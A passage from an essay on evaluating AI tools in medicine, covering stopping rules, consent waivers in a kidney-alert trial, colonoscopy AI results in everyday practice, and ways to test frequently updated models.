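| Checking alerts takes twice the planned time | The hospital raises the threshold or sends the alerts to other staff |
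| The hoped-for benefit has become very unlikely | The trial ends |

Choosing the numbers in advance, before anyone has a result to defend, matters more than their exact values. Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off at night or on a weekend without waiting for the board.

### Consent

The ethics boards waived patient consent for the kidney-alert trial because they considered the alert unlikely to affect patients' welfare, and because telling patients in the control group about their kidney injury would have given them much of the same information as the alert.

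The second reason is sound, but the first conflicts with the purpose of the trial. Wilson and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a fall in bad outcomes from 24.5% to 19.6%. A tool that might prevent a fifth of bad outcomes can't be called unlikely to affect welfare, and a tool that can change care that much might also make it worse. They later wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect", which is a stronger claim than their description of the harm as a hypothesis.

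Requiring everyone's consent would not necessarily have protected patients better. Many hospitals had already introduced such alerts without a trial, and therefore without asking patients. If consent rules make trials impractical but still let hospitals launch untested tools, hospitals will learn less about the harm. A better compromise is to waive individual consent only where asking would spoil the comparison, tell patients in general terms that the hospital is testing software, let them opt out, and monitor the trial as if the tool could do harm. Patients could also help plan the trial. Wilson and colleagues did not involve patients in planning theirs, partly because few people know much about acute kidney injury.

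### How well test results carry over

Results from selected settings may not hold in ordinary ones. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports that, across the 44 trials pooled by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Two trials in more ordinary practice found much less:

| | Patients | Detection rate with AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
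| Seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 497 | 38.4% | 37.7% |
| Five outpatient centres | 914 | 34.5% | 32.9% |

The first result comes from *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* and the second from *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*. Both trials are small. Combined, they give an estimated gain of about 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about four points to a gain of about six. That range excludes the eight-point gain in the pooled trials.

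The reason may be something other than the setting. The doctors in both trials were experienced and may have had less to gain from AI. The AI systems also differ. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* compared systems across 48 trials and found relative gains of 15% to 26% for the three with the best evidence. All of these trials involved real patients, so the gap between a laboratory and a hospital could be larger.

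*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds mixed results in field experiments. It suggests that experts gain more when they divide the work with the AI, while novices gain more when the AI helps them as they work. A laboratory test of one arrangement may therefore be a poor guide to how well the other works.

A bad laboratory result is probably more informative than a good one. If experienced users with plenty of time can't spot the AI's errors, they are unlikely to do better on a busy ward. If they can spot them, the hospital still has to find out whether they will after three months and with 40 other alerts to handle.

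### Testing models that change every few months

The kidney-alert trial enrolled patients from March 2018 to December 2019. A language model might go through several versions in that time, so the results would describe a product that nobody uses any longer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version during a trial and treating the result as evidence about that particular setup. This makes the trial easier to interpret, but it still takes just as long.

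The objection is strongest for long trials of a single version, but many advisers, including the kidney alert, follow rules that rarely change. Some findings also apply to later versions. If a treatment doesn't help patients, or a ward's staff have time for only 20 alerts a day, updating the model won't change that.

An organisation can keep a bank of past cases and test each new version on them before releasing it. Suppose the old version makes 200 errors in 2,000 cases and the new one makes 150, including 60 on cases the old version got right. Those 60 errors are the most dangerous for experienced users, as Bansal and colleagues' experiment with Marvin showed. In a few days, the organisation can test a group of these users on the 60 cases, mixed with ordinary ones. It has to replace the cases in the bank regularly, because developers may tune the model to them and users may remember them.

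A live comparison of two versions can also be quick if each person uses both. With the earlier correlations of 0.05 and 0.04, a comparison in which 35 people each made 500 decisions with each version could detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 77%. At 50 decisions a day per person, this would take 20 working days. The method works only if the right answers become known quickly and switching between versions does not confuse people.

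Most versions of an AI system are replaced before their effects on skill loss and patient outcomes can be measured. To study these effects, a trial can compare people who use whichever version is current with people who work without AI. The trial would not show which version caused a harm, but it would show whether adopting AI had been a good decision for the organisation. It has to start early, because an organisation that has given AI to everyone may no longer be able to form a control group. In METR's follow-up study, many programmers already refused to work without AI.
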